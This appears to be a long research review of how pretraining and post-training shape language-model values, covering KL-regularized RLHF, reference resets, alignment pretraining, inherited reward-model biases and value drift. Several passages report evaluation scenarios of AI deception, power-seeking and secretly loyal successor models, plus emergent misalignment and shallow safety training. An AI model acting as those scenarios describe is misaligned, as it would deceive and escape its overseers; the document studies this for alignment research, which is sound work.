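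An exact result for several reference models shows what mixing does. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the problem in which training pays a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference, with weights w_i that sum to one. The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_1(y)^{w_1} × π_2(y)^{w_2} × … × exp(r(y)/β)

This is the usual tilt, applied to a weighted geometric mean of the references. A response can occur only if every reference gives it nonzero probability. With forward KL penalties, the references combine into an ordinary average, so nonzero probability under one reference is enough. Suppose one model gives a certain answer 90% of the time and another gives it once in a million. With equal weights and before any reward is applied, the combined reference gives that answer about 0.3% of the time under the usual penalty and 45% under the forward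 one.

Suppose the two references are the latest model, with weight w, and the original, with weight 1 − w. Each round keeps a fraction w of the accumulated change in the log-odds and adds r/β. With a constant reward, the total change approaches r/[β(1 − w)], which is what a single round would produce with β(1 − w) in place of β. In the example with odds of 1 to 1,000, a weight of 0.5 on the original model limits the odds to 7.4 to 1,000, and a weight of 0.1 limits them to 22 to 1. Circular preferences may keep the model cycling, but they can't push it beyond a similar limit, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Keeping some weight on the original model in every round therefore restores a bound on the total change, though the bound is loose if the weight is small.

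### Long runs of reinforcement learning

The best-known use of hard resets in reinforcement learning is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), also from NVIDIA. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as a response to training that stalls after a few hundred steps with a fixed reference. The trained model reportedly solved some problems on which its base model failed at every attempt. Repeated tilting could produce this result without adding to the base model's support, since a response that the base model gives once in a million attempts will almost never appear in a test of a few hundred.

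Liu, Diao and colleagues trained their model in eight runs, with resets when validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, then recovered after a reset. By the end, first-attempt accuracy had improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in coding, and scores on logic puzzles had improved by 54.8%. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers between the required tags. The later runs also changed the data, the rewards, the number of samples and the permitted length of responses, so these gains don't isolate the effect of resetting.

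Long runs can still reach a plateau. *BroRL* (2025) started from a checkpoint of ProRL's second version that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 samples per prompt left the mathematics score almost unchanged at 62.0, while the puzzle score fell from 62.1 after 225 additional steps to about 61.5 after 535. A run from the same checkpoint with 512 samples per prompt reached 62.6 in mathematics and 62.7 on puzzles, in less time. Resets let a model keep changing, but they don't help it find rare successes. A response with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 samples and 40% of groups of 512.

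Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, replaced the fixed reference with a running average of the model's weights. After each update, the average keeps a fraction η of its old value and takes the rest from the current model. Their equations show how this differs from a fixed reference. If the reward keeps pushing in the same direction, the gap between the model and its average settles at a constant size, but both keep moving, at a fraction

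(1 − η) / (1 − η + c)

of the speed they would have without a penalty. Here c is the learning rate times β times the sensitivity of the model's outputs to its weights. With η = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the model moves at half speed. A fixed reference corresponds to η = 1, and the model eventually stops.

On seven question-answering datasets that required a search engine, the moving average raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 31.2% to 34.8%. A better way of estimating the KL divergence added a larger gain, bringing the score to 42.3%. On mathematics, the moving average also improved the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, so first attempts improved without a loss of variety. Zhang and Ba found that training all of the model's weights without a KL penalty led to collapse.

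### Controlled travel or a lost guarantee

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the SFT model isn't bad in itself, and is beneficial if the metrics improve. *What Broke & Why* takes the opposite view and recommends a fixed reference, because the reference is meant to protect the base model's abilities and refreshing it weakens that protection. It considers a refresh about every 100 steps safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. *TPMM-DPO* adds that noise in one round's preferences passes into the next reference and may grow in later rounds.

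The two sides want the penalty to serve different purposes. There is good evidence that a moving reference helps keep each update stable. But its design prevents it from preserving whatever the reward leaves out, because after a reset the penalty no longer measures deviation from the original model. Better scores can't settle the disagreement, since the metrics don't cover the dispositions at risk.

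A developer can at least measure the total drift by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and comparing the probabilities that both models give to the same responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Updating the reference moved the model further from the SFT model, but at the same total divergence, its answers scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness than those of a model trained with a fixed reference. If training were exact, a fixed-reference run with a suitably smaller β would produce the same model as a run that updates its reference. The difference in scores suggests that the two methods differ in practice, though the scores came from GPT-4 and covered only 150 provocative prompts.

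The same comparison would be useful for opinions and character traits, because total divergence alone doesn't show how well a model has kept them. If two models at equal divergence had kept their original traits equally well, resets would just be a more efficient way to reach a distance that a weaker penalty could also reach. If the refreshed model had lost more of its traits, accumulated error would be the likely cause.

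## Experiments that vary the pretraining

An assistant may resemble its base model without having inherited anything from it. Post-training data come from people and other language models, so they could produce much the same habits from scratch. A better test is to give models with different pretraining identical post-training and compare the resulting assistants. If they differ by more than the chance variation between training runs, the difference must come from their base models.

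The exponential tilt gives a benchmark for such comparisons. Suppose one base model's odds of giving a certain answer are eight times another's. Training both to the exact optimum with the same reward and β would keep that ratio at eight, while post-training that completely overwrote both models would reduce it to one. Actual training may produce some other ratio.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues built preferences into pretraining by conditioning the model on them. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), this worked better than adding the preferences afterwards. That result concerns when best to teach a preference. More recent experiments hold post-training fixed and measure how much of a difference introduced before post-training remains afterwards.

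### Pretraining on documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline used unfiltered text. For a second model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two more, they added synthetic documents to the unfiltered text, making up about 1% of the tokens. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

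The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions, with nearly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. None drew on the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

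On the article questions, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding the documents about good behaviour cut this to 9%, while filtering out discussion of AI cut it only to 31%. On the textbook questions, the rate was 40% for the baseline, 6% with those documents and 22% with filtering. Adding the documents about bad behaviour raised the rate on the article questions to 51% but did not change it on the textbook questions.

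Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way on Olmo 3's data, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. They tested the resulting models with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions. It includes models given synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end.

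| Change to the pretraining data | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good behaviour, at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
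| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour, at the very end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

After post-training, with the system prompt, the baseline made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that read about good behaviour throughout. So a large difference between the base models survived more than two million examples of ordinary post-training, but not in the proportions that exact tilting would give. Before post-training, the baseline's odds of a misaligned choice were 8 times those of the model with good documents throughout, and about 90 times those of the model that got them at the very end. Afterwards, both ratios were about 5, so the size of the gap between two base models was a poor guide to the size of the gap between the assistants. Average rates over thousands of questions needn't follow the tilting formula exactly even if every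 question does, but this is a big discrepancy.

The model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout was slightly worse than the baseline before post-training and clearly better after it, at 21% against 34%. Applying the same reweighting to both base models would not reverse their order in this way on a single question. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with plenty of early exposure to bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. Models trained on the documents only late in training stayed worse than the baseline, which fits this explanation. But those models were also trained on far fewer of the documents, so the amount may matter as well as the timing.

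Post-training also made the best models worse. Without a system prompt, the rate rose from 9% to 13% for the model trained on good documents throughout, and from 1% to 15% for the model that got them last. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. Their documents were about deception and power-seeking by AI, whereas Olmo 3's safety data are mostly about toxic content and users who ask for dangerous help.

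Adding documents late in training was fairly effective and used far less synthetic data. Midtraining makes up roughly the last 10% of base-model training, and the models that got documents only then, or only at the very end, saw a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Adding good documents only in midtraining achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from adding them throughout with the system prompt, and about half without it. A developer could therefore change an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

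Capabilities fell modestly. The average score across seven benchmarks was 49% for the baseline, 45% with good documents throughout and 47% with good documents added late. Some individual scores fell further. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model with good documents throughout scored 55%, compared with 66% for the baseline. Some of these differences may be noise, because Tice and colleagues could do only one training run per model.

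The 34% figure may make the method look more effective than it is. The baseline was the model most inclined to pick an option because of its position in the list. A model that chose purely by position would score 50% once the researchers averaged over both orders, so some of the baseline's misaligned choices may reflect confusion about the format. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was not pretrained on these documents, chose the misaligned action only 13% of the time with the same system prompt. This shows that a model can score about as well without special documents, but not what made the difference, because Olmo 3 had over ten times as much pretraining and a reinforcement learning stage.

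The effect was also narrow. The documents barely changed scores for the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of their effect on darker traits such as narcissism. Midtraining on fiction with virtuous AI characters improved the misalignment scores much less than the targeted documents did. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the models trained on good documents became broadly misaligned just as the others did.

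### When a value enters pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger advantage to starting early. The researchers had another model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging the content against a written set of values. Each comment followed a special marker for the assistant. The researchers wanted to teach the model being pretrained a persona, a character with consistent values, that post-training could then attach to the assistant.

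The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained on the comments from the start, another only in the final phase, and a third, ordinary model never saw them. Minder and colleagues trained the first two on exactly the same tokens in a different order. All three then went through identical SFT on 300,000 conversations whose answers expressed the same values. On moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted, the model with early comments chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. Late comments were no better than ordinary pretraining on this test, but they did make models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

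The experiment also gives clearer evidence of inheritance than a difference in scores. The comments and the SFT answers often cited numbered articles from the list of values. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a given article and trained again. The ordinary model then never cited that article, but the model with early comments still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, on average over five articles. It could only have learned those citations in pretraining.

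But the pretrained values carried over mainly when post-training drew on them. When the researchers replaced the SFT answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts, most of the early model's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared.

It isn't clear why late documents worked so well for Tice and colleagues and so poorly here. Their documents described AI systems choosing between the same kinds of action as in the test, which teaches the behavior more directly than a comment on a web page does. The measure matters too, because Minder and colleagues found that the early advantage on dilemmas was only about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens. Feeding both kinds of document to the same model at different times would help settle this.

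### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for 32 cognitive biases that nobody had planted, unlike the dispositions planted in pretraining in the previous two experiments. One was the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. For each bias, the researchers compared a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version meant to elicit the bias, and scored the difference on a scale from −1 to 1.

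To test whether biases come from the base model or from fine-tuning, one study fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times with different random seeds. Pretraining many models from scratch would have cost too much. If fine-tuning creates the biases, models with the same instruction data should have similar biases, and if the biases come from the base model, models with the same base should.

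The models' pattern of cognitive biases mostly followed the base model. A silhouette score measures how much closer the members of a group are to one another than to the other group, with a maximum of 1. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The ranking is clear, but 0.104 is low, so the two base-model groups overlapped a great deal. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ranking in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. That replication matters because their own runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and may leave more of the base model intact.

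The biases often did not show up before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After each model's original fine-tuning, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of bias associated with their base model. So the base model influenced the result in a way that its initial behaviour did not reveal. Itzhak and colleagues posit a latent bias that fine-tuning brings to the surface. The exact tilt depends only on output probabilities and rewards, so it includes no latent bias, but a network's internal representations can affect how it generalises from new examples. "Pretraining" here also covers every other difference between the two base models, including their size and architecture.

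Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, varied the pretraining data while keeping the architecture fixed. They trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, then gave them all the same SFT. They measured accuracy and confidence on 20 benchmarks, defining confidence as the average probability a model assigned to the answer it chose. They then checked whether mixtures that ranked high on each measure before SFT also ranked high afterwards.

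For confidence in the smaller models, the correlation averaged 0.87 on commonsense questions and 0.82 on science, so SFT left the ordering of the mixtures largely intact. The exception was natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where the correlation was only 0.21. From the smaller models to the larger ones, the average correlation across all benchmarks fell from nearly 0.7 to about 0.4 for confidence but rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 for accuracy.

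Larger models showed less of a tendency for confidence on related benchmarks to rise and fall together across mixtures, except in natural language inference, where the effect of scale was again reversed and the tendency was stronger. Fan and colleagues suggest that larger models may develop a more consistent strategy for inference, but they did not test this.

They also compared confidence with accuracy across benchmarks as a rough measure of calibration, or how well a model's certainty matches its chance of being right. The correlation was about 0.8 for science and slightly negative for commonsense, both before and after SFT, so instruction data did little to correct the existing mismatch on commonsense.

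These correlations are imprecise because there are only nine mixtures. A correlation of 0.4 on a single benchmark is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. A high correlation also shows only that differences between models persisted. If SFT had made every model much more confident by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Reward models with a prior of their own

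The theory so far has treated the reward as separate from pretraining and able to correct its mistakes. In practice, developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained or instruction-tuned language model. Christian and colleagues tested whether the reward model's scores still reflect that language model.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored a long list of possible one-word answers to 54 questions, half about the greatest thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about the worst. The researchers then used word lists from psychology to compare how each model ranked words for agency (individual goals, such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships, such as love and family).

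When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as one would expect if the scores reflect something like a value. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would score higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

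The difference between the two families was easier to see among the highest-scoring answers. On average, the top ten included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Both families favoured communion, but the Llama-based models did so less. Results for a second set of word lists were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a general preference for those words than a moral view.

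Different developers had trained many of these reward models on different data, so Christian and colleagues checked whether the same pattern existed before any reward training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to the words. The agency–communion difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

In another analysis, Christian and colleagues used the reward that would turn one language model into another under the exponential tilt. This reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities. They weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, so that words both models were very unlikely to produce did not dominate. For the question about the greatest thing, with Gemma being turned into Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart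 from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of models from the two families, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

To test inheritance directly, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct with identical settings and preference data. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early on, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the data made little difference, but the quantity mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap.

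That threshold doesn't hold for every model. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and its difference from the others had not closed after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also still large between Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their method deliberately preserves the original network's language abilities. The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they show only that reward models inherit the difference from those models. The evidence linking it to pretraining is the comparison of word probabilities.

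A simple model shows why this matters for alignment. Suppose the learned reward is h(y) + c ln p(y), where h is what the raters' choices taught, p is the probability of response y under the language model that the reward model came from, and c measures how much of that model's leaning remains. Putting this into the exponential tilt gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p(y)^(c/β) × exp(h(y)/β)

The reward model's starting point acts as another prior, with a weight of c/β. A developer who lowers β to give the raters more influence relative to the reference model also increases this hidden prior's weight.

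Suppose a reference model answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%, raters like both answers equally, and the reward model came from the same network. If the reward model had inherited no leaning, the split would stay at 60–40 whatever the value of β. With a leaning of c = 0.1, "love" rises to 69% when β = 0.1 and to 77% when β = 0.05, even though the raters have no preference between the answers. A reward model from a different family would instead pull the assistant towards that family's preferences. Real inheritance is surely less regular than this formula, and Christian and colleagues measured reward scores, not the behaviour of assistants trained on them. But their results undermine the idea that the reward reflects only the raters' preferences.

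DPO avoids this particular problem, but the AI judges that often label its preference pairs may still have leanings of their own.

### Small models, simple tests and light post-training

The experiments that varied pretraining from scratch used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial systems. The evidence on how pretraining's effects change with scale is mixed. The advantage of early values grew with scale for Minder and colleagues, as did the difference between Llama and Gemma. But Fan and colleagues found that replacing one source of web text with another, filtered for educational value, raised accuracy on natural language inference by 5 percentage points at 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion.

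The tests also differ a lot from how people use assistants. They mostly measured choices between fixed options or scores for single words, partly because models this small can't carry out long tasks. A model that picks the right option in a question about deception may still deceive when it is working on its own with tools. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used models of up to 110 billion parameters, found that a model can also pick the wrong option but behave well when it is doing a task.

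In one experiment, a model was midtrained on documents about a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, then fine-tuned on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often.

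This result also shows that the effect of pretraining depends on the post-training that an experiment holds fixed. If a difference survives one recipe, pretraining has a lasting effect under that recipe, but another recipe might remove the difference with very little data, provided the data address the same choice. Olmo 3's safety examples barely covered the situations in Tice and colleagues' test, so the difference from pretraining was unusually likely to survive.

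None of the experiments with models pretrained from scratch included reinforcement learning, on which leading developers now spend heavily. In one comparison by Baines and colleagues, midtraining raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when followed by SFT, but by only 8 when followed instead by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. They also cite two conflicting findings. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, while Anthropic researchers reported in May that some effects of training on documents about a model's values lasted through reinforcement learning.

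## Measurements during post-training and after it is reversed

Comparing assistants built on different base models shows how much of the difference between the base models remains after post-training, but not when the rest disappeared. Researchers can find out when by saving copies of a model (checkpoints) during post-training and asking each one the same questions. They can also train an aligned model in the opposite direction to see how easily it returns to its earlier behavior.

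### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) followed four base models through SFT and preference training: Llama 3 3B and 8B, and Qwen3 4B and 8B. Each checkpoint answered 50 questions on each of 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, five times per question. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that an answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these over the topic's questions to get the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the ratings by hand and found 92% agreement.

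SFT changed stances early. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The models picked up these leanings from the datasets, which nobody had chosen for their opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

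Some of the shift towards neutrality is probably a change in how the model answers rather than in its views. Bhatia and colleagues found that 62% of 500 neutral examples from WildChat were refusals, while the rest gave a balanced answer. A stance score can't distinguish a model that has weighed both sides from one that has learned to refuse to discuss the subject. Base models also don't reliably answer questions, so an early change in stance may partly reflect the model learning to answer.

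The test also tends to miss rare positions. With 250 answers per topic, a stance that a model takes once in 1,000 answers has a 78% chance of not appearing at all. The scores show which position a model usually takes, which is only a small part of its dispositions on a topic.

### Preference training with and without a gap in values

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO and SimPO, which uses no reference model, on two standard preference datasets. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

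| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| | Oppose | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| | Oppose | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| Climate action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |
| | Oppose | −1 | +10 | −3 |

All of these changes are smaller than the 38-point shift from SFT, but SimPO's 27 points and PPO's 20 are too large to call "minimal". The added support came almost entirely from answers that had been neutral. One plausible reason is that UltraFeedback rates answers partly on helpfulness, so the refusals a model learned from WildChat would tend to score lower than answers that take a position. Opinions would then shift as a side effect, like British spelling in the earlier example.

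Bhatia and colleagues say the drifts weren't larger because, in both standard datasets, the preferred and rejected responses mostly take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Under the exponential tilt, training on pairs like these should do little to change the odds between stances.

To test this explanation, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. The next table shows how much the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model, again in percentage points and starting from SFT on WildChat.

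| Preferred stance | Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Climate action | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Oppose | Abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| | Immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| | Climate action | +4 | +57 | +2 |

With DPO, these pairs moved stances several times further than UltraFeedback had, although there were less than a sixth as many. Preference training can therefore override the values that SFT establishes, but ordinary preference data seldom trains the model to change them. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that was rare after SFT. This holds for immigration but not for abortion, where opposition rose by 90 percentage points and so must have ended at 90% or more.

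I would trust the comparison between datasets more than the one between algorithms.

DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small shifts to its KL penalty and SimPO's to its margin, but the lower learning rate could explain both. SimPO's results also look like those of a run that stopped early. SimPO's loss doesn't include the starting model, yet training strengthened support far more readily than opposition, which was rare to begin with.

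PPO also produced a much larger change when it started from a model after SFT on Alpaca. Training with the opposing answers preferred then raised opposition by 16 to 54 points, depending on the topic. The paper prints identical figures for a Llama and a Qwen model here, so one set is probably a copying error. Opposition thus changed very little in one case and a lot in the other, under the same penalty.

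Bhatia and colleagues note that a later blog post by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), reports the same pattern for safety.

### One-sided training and the opposite view

When a model's usual answer changes, the model may still be able to give its earlier one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured both the usual answer and the ability to give the other. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two answers that represent opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the two choices reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, then tested each copy on unseen questions, including some about work and family, two topics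 they had excluded from training.

Each checkpoint has three measurements. The default is how often the model picks the trained pole when nobody asks for either. A question counts as steerable if the model answers from each pole when instructed to. It counts as recognised if the model can identify which answer belongs to which pole.

Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions and recognised the poles on 76%. After three passes through the SFT data, it chose the trained pole by default on every question, while steerability fell to 0.9% and recognition to 11%. Results for work and family were similar. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

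For reinforcement learning, Dierking and colleagues trained reward models and varied the KL penalty. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so the values below are converted.) The default reached the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. The exponential tilt predicts a sharp rise like this. For a reward gap of 0.3, typical of their reward models, the tilt multiplies the odds by 4.5 at β = 0.2 and by more than three million at β = 0.02. When the simulated raters split 55 to 45, the reward gaps were at most about 0.01, and the default reached the trained pole on only 70% of questions even at β = 0.001.

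With DPO, the default shifted almost completely at every β tested, but steerability depended on β, staying above 80% at β = 2 and falling below 25% at β = 0.05. A strong penalty (high β) can therefore let a model's usual answer change while preserving its ability to give the other one.

In the reinforcement learning runs, steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster with a weaker penalty. But when the models wrote answers in their own words, steerability depended mainly on the length of training, and the runs with a stronger penalty ended up slightly less steerable. This may be because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two answer options on the training questions. It didn't cover prompts that ask for a particular pole, and it didn't stop both options from becoming less likely together. At β = 0.1, the trained models gave the two answer letters only 13% of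 the next-token probability on average, compared with over 90% for the base model. So a high β in this setup doesn't mean that the model as a whole stayed close to where it started.

### Whether the untrained pole is lost

The written answers suggest that the model can still express much of the opposite view after SFT. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested pole. When instructed to argue for the untrained pole, Llama 3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 after it. The same trained model almost never picked that pole's answer when choosing from a list.

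Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed models only to recognise which answer expresses which pole. Steerability on unseen questions rose from near zero to 95%, while the models still defaulted to the trained pole on 90% of questions. In their written answers, the models became more steerable than before any training, although 13% of those answers were too malformed to count.

This quick recovery doesn't prove that the ability was there all along, because the extra training taught it directly, using recognition questions that cover both poles and closely resemble the steering prompts. In a second experiment, on political survey questions, the base model recognised the positions of two demographic groups on only 13% of questions, but on 64% after one-sided training followed by recognition training. Recognition training can evidently produce an ability that the starting model didn't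 show. Separating recovery from new learning would require comparing how much training a collapsed model needs with how much a model that never had the ability needs.

For the cultural dimensions, the written answers are the better evidence that the untrained pole is hard to reach rather than gone, because they came from the collapsed models before any repair.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from collapsing. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a second KL penalty for deviating from that target. At the new optimum, the odds between two perspectives are a weighted geometric mean of the target odds and the odds at the usual optimum. Within each perspective, the responses keep the proportions they would have had without the target. In the earlier tea and coffee example, the usual optimum at β = 1 gave tea odds of 1:6.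 With a target of 60% tea, or odds of 3:2, and equal weights, the odds become √(1/6 × 3/2), or 1:2, so the model recommends tea a third of the time.

### Where in a response the deviation falls

Researchers also study post-training by comparing a base model with its aligned version one token at a time. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues found that the two usually favour the same next token when given the same preceding text, and that many of the differences involve stylistic words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

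Alignment can change a model's behaviour greatly while leaving most of its token choices unchanged, so a count of unchanged tokens is a poor measure of changed behaviour. Suppose a base model opens its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 1% of the time, training raises this to 99%, and each opening leads to the same continuation as before. In a 200-token response, 99.5% of the token choices are unaffected, but the model now almost always refuses where it used to almost always comply. The divergence is 4.5 nats, all of it at the first token.

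Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have since derived a formula that helps explain why early tokens matter. Let p be the probability that a response will turn out aligned, given its text so far. A small change to the next token's logits affects the overall rate of aligned responses in proportion to three quantities: the probability of reaching that point in the text, p(1 − p), and how far the change favours tokens typical of aligned responses over tokens typical of other responses.

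They attribute the importance of early tokens to the first factor, since a short opening is more probable than any particular long one. But there are also more long openings, and the probabilities of all openings of any given length sum to one. The second factor seems a better explanation. It is 0.25 when the outcome is evenly balanced and only 0.01 when p is 99%, so later tokens have little effect on the outcome once a model has written "I can't help with that".

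### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so minimising the training loss is the same as minimising the length of the encoded data.

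Ji and colleagues then consider a model that compresses a very large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a still smaller third dataset together. If the pretraining dataset is k times the size of the alignment dataset, their theorem implies that enlarging the third dataset changes the model's compression of the alignment data about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same force. The proof assumes that each dataset's probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for much of the total. They name this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

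A larger problem is that developers don't train on all the data together. Suppose a model's refusal rate matched the pooled rate in a million pretraining examples, 10% of which are refusals, and 10,000 alignment examples, all of which are refusals. It would refuse 10.9% of the time, so alignment would barely work. But Bhatia and colleagues saw SFT change stances by tens of points within a fraction of one run. Alignment data come last in real training, so their influence isn't proportional to their quantity.

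The experiments can be judged separately from the theorem. To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues divided one pass of SFT into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each. They trained earlier checkpoints on responses sampled from later ones, and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones. The later checkpoints reached a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 when the last checkpoint was trained on the first one's responses and 0.235 in the other direction. Some other differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

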